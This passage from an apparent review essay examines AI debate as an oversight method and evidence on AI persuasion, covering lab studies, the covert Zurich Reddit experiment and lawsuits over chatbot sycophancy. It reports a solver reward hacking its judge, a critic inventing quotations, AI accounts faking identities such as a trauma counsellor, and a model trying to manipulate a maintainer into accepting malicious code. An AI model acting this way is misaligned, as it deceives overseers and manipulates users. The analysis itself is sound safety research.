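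The average for single advisers hides two large opposite effects. The table shows them separately, using Rahman and colleagues' results for each combination of adviser and initial answer.

| What the judge heard | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Both sides | 63% | 70% |

A lone misleading adviser moved judges about as far from the truth as a lone honest one moved them towards it, much as in the quiz experiments with one speaker. Hearing both sides gave the truth a modest advantage. Judges did 14 points worse with a debate than with an honest adviser alone, but 33 points better than with a misleading adviser alone. Debate therefore limits the harm a misleading adviser can do, but a judge who could be sure an adviser was honest would do better to listen to that adviser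 alone.

Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates ended with a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Judges with sceptical views also became more accurate after debates, but their gain over a single adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a larger group of 507 people, who judged statements about little-known developments in science and technology, including whether a market for supersonic air travel ever existed. In the main experiment, each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.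 The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. When judges had a single adviser instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

But guessing would give 50%, and these judges started well below that, partly because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a mistaken view of the topic. If the debate had only confused them all into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by nearly nine points. The group with a single adviser started near 50%, so guessing could not have raised its accuracy much. Judging from the percentages, this experiment had 92 judges, too few for 57.6% to be reliably better than chance. The study is good evidence that debate can undermine false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads people to true ones.

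Combining judges' answers may help. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added no further benefit.

### AI judges and training

Paying people to judge the many debates that training requires would be too expensive, so developers would mostly use AI judges. In the same study, AI judges weaker than the debaters gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the stronger AI judges already knew many of the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy.

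When the researchers instructed judges to hold a false general belief, debate sometimes strengthened it. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given such instructions, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Some judges may have been following the instruction rather than weighing the debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after hearing the critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one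 independent criticism.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the first clear evidence that debate can improve training. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. By the end of training, nearly all its solutions included text that imitated the judge or the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%.

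The critic sometimes argued dishonestly. Before the researchers limited its length, it won almost every debate by writing more, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Human listeners may have a similar weakness, because the number of claims closely predicted persuasion in conversations with AI. Limited to 100 words, the critic mixed genuine objections with quibbles about wording. When the judge was weaker still, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge tended to believe them.

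In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with rewards that depended on the correct answer. A version rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but a version rewarded for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Refuting a lie can therefore be hard even for a speaker that recognises it. In this test, the judge may have been too hard to sway, or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what worked.

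One proposal is to train AI to be persuasive only when it is right. Asking philosophers to grade an AI's arguments would teach it to persuade philosophers, whether or not its conclusions were true. On questions with known answers, a developer could instead penalise the AI whenever graders approved of a wrong argument. This is meant to make the AI less persuasive when it is wrong, even about questions nobody can check. But the AI might just learn which questions have known answers and hold back only on those. It also can't hold back when it mistakes a false conclusion for a true one.

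Some models may already argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' answers to 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate before an AI judge. All four won more often when defending their own answers. Yet when another AI compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The judge also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, that alone could explain why they won more often when defending them.

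### What debate implies about a ceiling

In the ideal game, debate allows very little false persuasion, because a perfect opponent would expose every lie. With real speakers, a judge can still protect herself from false arguments by not believing any that depend on many unchecked steps. But she will then miss true conclusions that only such arguments support, just as buyers who ignore sellers' uncheckable praise miss some good cars. The experiments suggest that few people are this strict. After hearing both sides, judges in the COVID-19 study were still wrong about 30% of the time.

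For listeners like these, debate mostly shifts the point at which checking fails. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the solver's accuracy fell, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss. A wider gap between speakers and judge might need further remedies. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than three other contests between a supervisor and a stronger AI, but all four worked less often as the stronger AI's advantage grew.

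The speakers' capability alone does not determine how far debate restores the advantage of truth. Two equally capable speakers would leave the judge's biases in place, and either could exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists good human input among what debate still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

The listener also needs access to an opposing speaker. Most conversations with a chatbot include no opposing speaker, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that even when there is a rival AI, it may not be able to catch the first one's lies.

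## What is seen outside the laboratory

Nearly everyone in the experiments on AI persuasion had agreed to take part, and most were paid to keep reading. Outside a study, people can scroll past a message, close it or never open it.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on users of r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in an experiment. A user whose view changes can award the commenter a mark called a delta. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments through 34 accounts that posed as ordinary users.

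For each post, language models drafted 16 replies. Another model chose the best in a tournament, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies used no information about the person who wrote the post. Others used a model's guesses about the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers also told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

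The accounts seem to have been better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had paid raters judge its arguments on similar posts. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what models can do. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because raters' opinions and deltas are different measures, or because the Zurich models were allowed to make things up.

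The success figure is also uncertain. The preprint was taken down after the experiment became public, and some users wondered whether the accounts had partly been arguing with other bots. A percentile also does not give a success rate, because if most users seldom win a delta, an account can rank near the top and still fail most of the time.

The experiment had already ended when the researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, although people often say that the outcry stopped it. The moderators announced it publicly on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum forbids undisclosed bots, and that the accounts had profiled them and lied about who they were. One account claimed to be a rape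 victim, another a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Jaidka and Ahmed later used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of the comments.

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the other person or corrected them | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as research or a law | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
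| Claimed personal experience | 64.7% |
| Mentioned the other person's identity, such as their politics or age | 46.1% |
| Treated vivid cases as a guide to how common something is | 43.8% |
| Claimed an identity, such as a profession | 42.9% |
| Dismissed contrary evidence (confirmation bias) | 24.4% |
| Ignored known base rates | 1.4% |

Jaidka and Ahmed describe confirmation bias as especially common, but it ranks fifth of eight biases in their own counts. They also say the AI claimed authority far more often than people on the forum usually do, though they took the human figures from earlier studies rather than from the same discussions. None of this shows that the biases changed anyone's mind. Human commenters argue from vivid anecdotes too, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments that won deltas with those that did not.

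The invented experience is the clearest case of manipulation. A language model has never counselled anyone or grown up anywhere, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied partly on false testimony. A sensible reader gives some weight to what a trauma counsellor has seen, so this deceit can work without any flaw in her reasoning, as long as she cannot check who is speaking. The comments also contained arguments that readers could examine and reject. Since none of the versions had to be honest, nobody knows how many deltas those arguments would have won on their own.

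Nobody paid these readers, but they were still unusually willing listeners. They had written out an opinion and asked strangers to change it.

### Getting people to listen

Most people are much less willing to talk politics with an AI. In a test described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 typed at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) typed at least two. Science's August 2026 feature, *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?*, reports that 73 of some 8,000 people accepted the offer.

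In one of their survey experiments, where people had signed up to take part, a conversation raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. If the people who answered the advertisement were equally persuadable, the campaign would gain one lasting supporter for every 2,300 people who saw it. A more persuasive AI could increase the lasting effect at most twentyfold, from 5 points to 100. Getting everyone who saw the advertisement to talk would multiply the number of supporters gained by more than a hundred.

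Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assume that the chatbot would keep its full effect in the real world, while video would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate, 14%, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

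Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7% of them. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, which would be 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 texted.

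The election result is weak evidence, because a party can lose for many reasons that have nothing to do with its advertisements. The spending was also on advertisements made with AI, so it is weak evidence about conversation, where AI did best in experiments. The reply rate is more informative. It suggests that the main difficulty is starting the conversation, since an hour is a long time to spend texting a campaign.

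Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far their content had spread. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Volunteers have already agreed to pay attention, they probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon (2026) similarly argues, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon is writing about persuasion by reasons that people can inspect, but a manipulator also needs people's attention, and deceit may help get it. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally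 persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, so posing as a person may help more with getting a reply than with persuading someone afterwards.

### How good AI is overall

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, has tried to combine the experiments with the real-world record into a single estimate. It uses four rough tiers of ability:

- the median person;
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales;
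- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person;
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

In October 2026 Linch rated AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is consistent with the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, because Linch counts a much wider range of skills, including building relationships, shaping what whole groups believe and inventing new ideologies. An AI could be superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in 15 minutes of text but mediocre at most of these other skills. Linch also notes that the professional fundraisers whom AI outperformed were asking for fractions of a pound, so the result may be weak evidence about larger gifts.

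The estimate is harder to defend as a measure of skill. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the experiments, but those effects depend on opportunity as well as ability. AI's small effect on elections is therefore better evidence about the limits of access and attention than about how well it would persuade someone who listened. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) concluded in December that AI remained "well within the human range today" but could soon exceed it.

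### Why influence might go unnoticed

The Zurich accounts argued with people for four months, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet. OpenAI has described only the influence operations it caught, and clumsy operations are presumably easier to catch than skilful ones. The scores Tadepalli cites come from 2024, when the available models were much weaker.

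Safeguards may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.2 mostly refused when Costello and colleagues asked it to promote conspiracy theories, but other leading models complied, so a determined campaign could easily have found a model to use.

An effect on an election would also be hard to see. If polls can miss by four points for unrelated reasons, comparing them with the result can't reveal a half-point shift caused by AI, though a shift that small can decide a close race. Individual cases show that people are trying to use AI for influence, but not whether it works. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment and state-linked workers who use it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. In one of the institute's own tests, a model working on a security challenge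 used social engineering: it tried to manipulate the human maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, warns that a persuasion attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt or influence a vulnerable person who was not tested.

These are good reasons to give the lack of visible influence less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose there would be a 40% chance of seeing no clear sign of influence if AI were already changing a great many votes, and a 95% chance if it were not. Seeing no clear sign should then cut the odds of widespread influence by a factor of about 2.4. Anyone who thinks hidden influence is the most likely explanation should say what evidence would count against it.

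The stronger reply to Tadepalli and Simon is that many people start the conversation themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots already had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Campaigns struggle to get attention because they are strangers to their audience, but a company that wanted to slant its chatbot's answers would already have its daily users' attention without buying advertisements or paying anyone.

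### Long private conversations

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged users' paranoia and delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily, and some models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that the chatbot wins people's trust by being agreeable and then reinforces their delusions. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and dozens of private suits are under way.

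The states still have to prove all this. OpenAI answers that no system can be perfect and that it has added parental controls, reminders to take breaks and other protections. The eight complaints should not count as eight independent pieces of evidence, since the states share lawyers and much of the text is identical.

The conditions in such cases are very different from those in the experiments. A volunteer typically spends about ten minutes with an AI that argues against her view on a subject the researcher chose. Someone at home may talk to a chatbot for hours, night after night, about her marriage or a discovery she thinks she has made. Nobody else hears the conversation. Unlike a suspect under interrogation, she can stop whenever she likes, but if she has drifted away from her friends, there may be nobody left to tell her she is wrong.

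In the experiments, researchers assigned the AI a conclusion to persuade people of, whereas in the alleged cases of delusion, the belief often seems to begin with the user, and the chatbot agrees with it. This may not be persuasion in the usual sense, because the chatbot may not be directed towards any particular belief. If a company deliberately made it agree to keep people talking, as the states allege, that would be manipulation. If the agreement is instead an unintended result of training on answers that users liked, the harm could still be the same.

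Agreement, like repetition, can do a lot of damage if the listener mistakes it for evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, and he talks to a chatbot that would agree with him whether or not they were. If he treats each agreement as an independent opinion that doubles his odds, six of them will take him to 88%, even if the chatbot isn't eloquent and tells him nothing new.

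Some experiments support this mechanism. Jaidka and Ahmed summarise work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models endorse users' actions much more often than people do. Endorsement made users surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship. This shows that agreement alone can affect how people judge themselves and what they intend to do, though these effects are far from delusions.

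Case reports are most useful for showing what is possible. If the chat logs are genuine and complete, a single case can show that a person became steadily more deluded while a chatbot agreed at every step. A small average effect in an experiment can't rule this out. If only one person in 10,000 were this susceptible, an experiment on 5,000 people would have a 61% chance of including none of them, even if it recruited from the whole population and lasted for months.

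As with false confessions, case reports can't show how often this happens, because they leave out everyone who used the chatbot in the same way and came to no harm. Lawyers also choose the most striking cases to bring to court. Even a large number of cases might mean little without a comparison to the usual rate of delusions. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and one in 10,000 would have developed a delusion that year anyway. Then 10,000 people would have both a new delusion and a record of talking to a chatbot, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

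Causes are just as hard to establish from individual histories. A person who is becoming ill may withdraw from her friends and start talking to a chatbot all night, so the illness could cause the long conversations rather than the other way round. The chatbot could also then worsen a delusion it did not start. Logs can help establish the order of events, but not what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

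Comparing heavy users with light ones would not solve this, because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to become heavy users. A company could learn more by releasing a less agreeable version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the rest, then comparing how many people in each half later showed signs of delusion.
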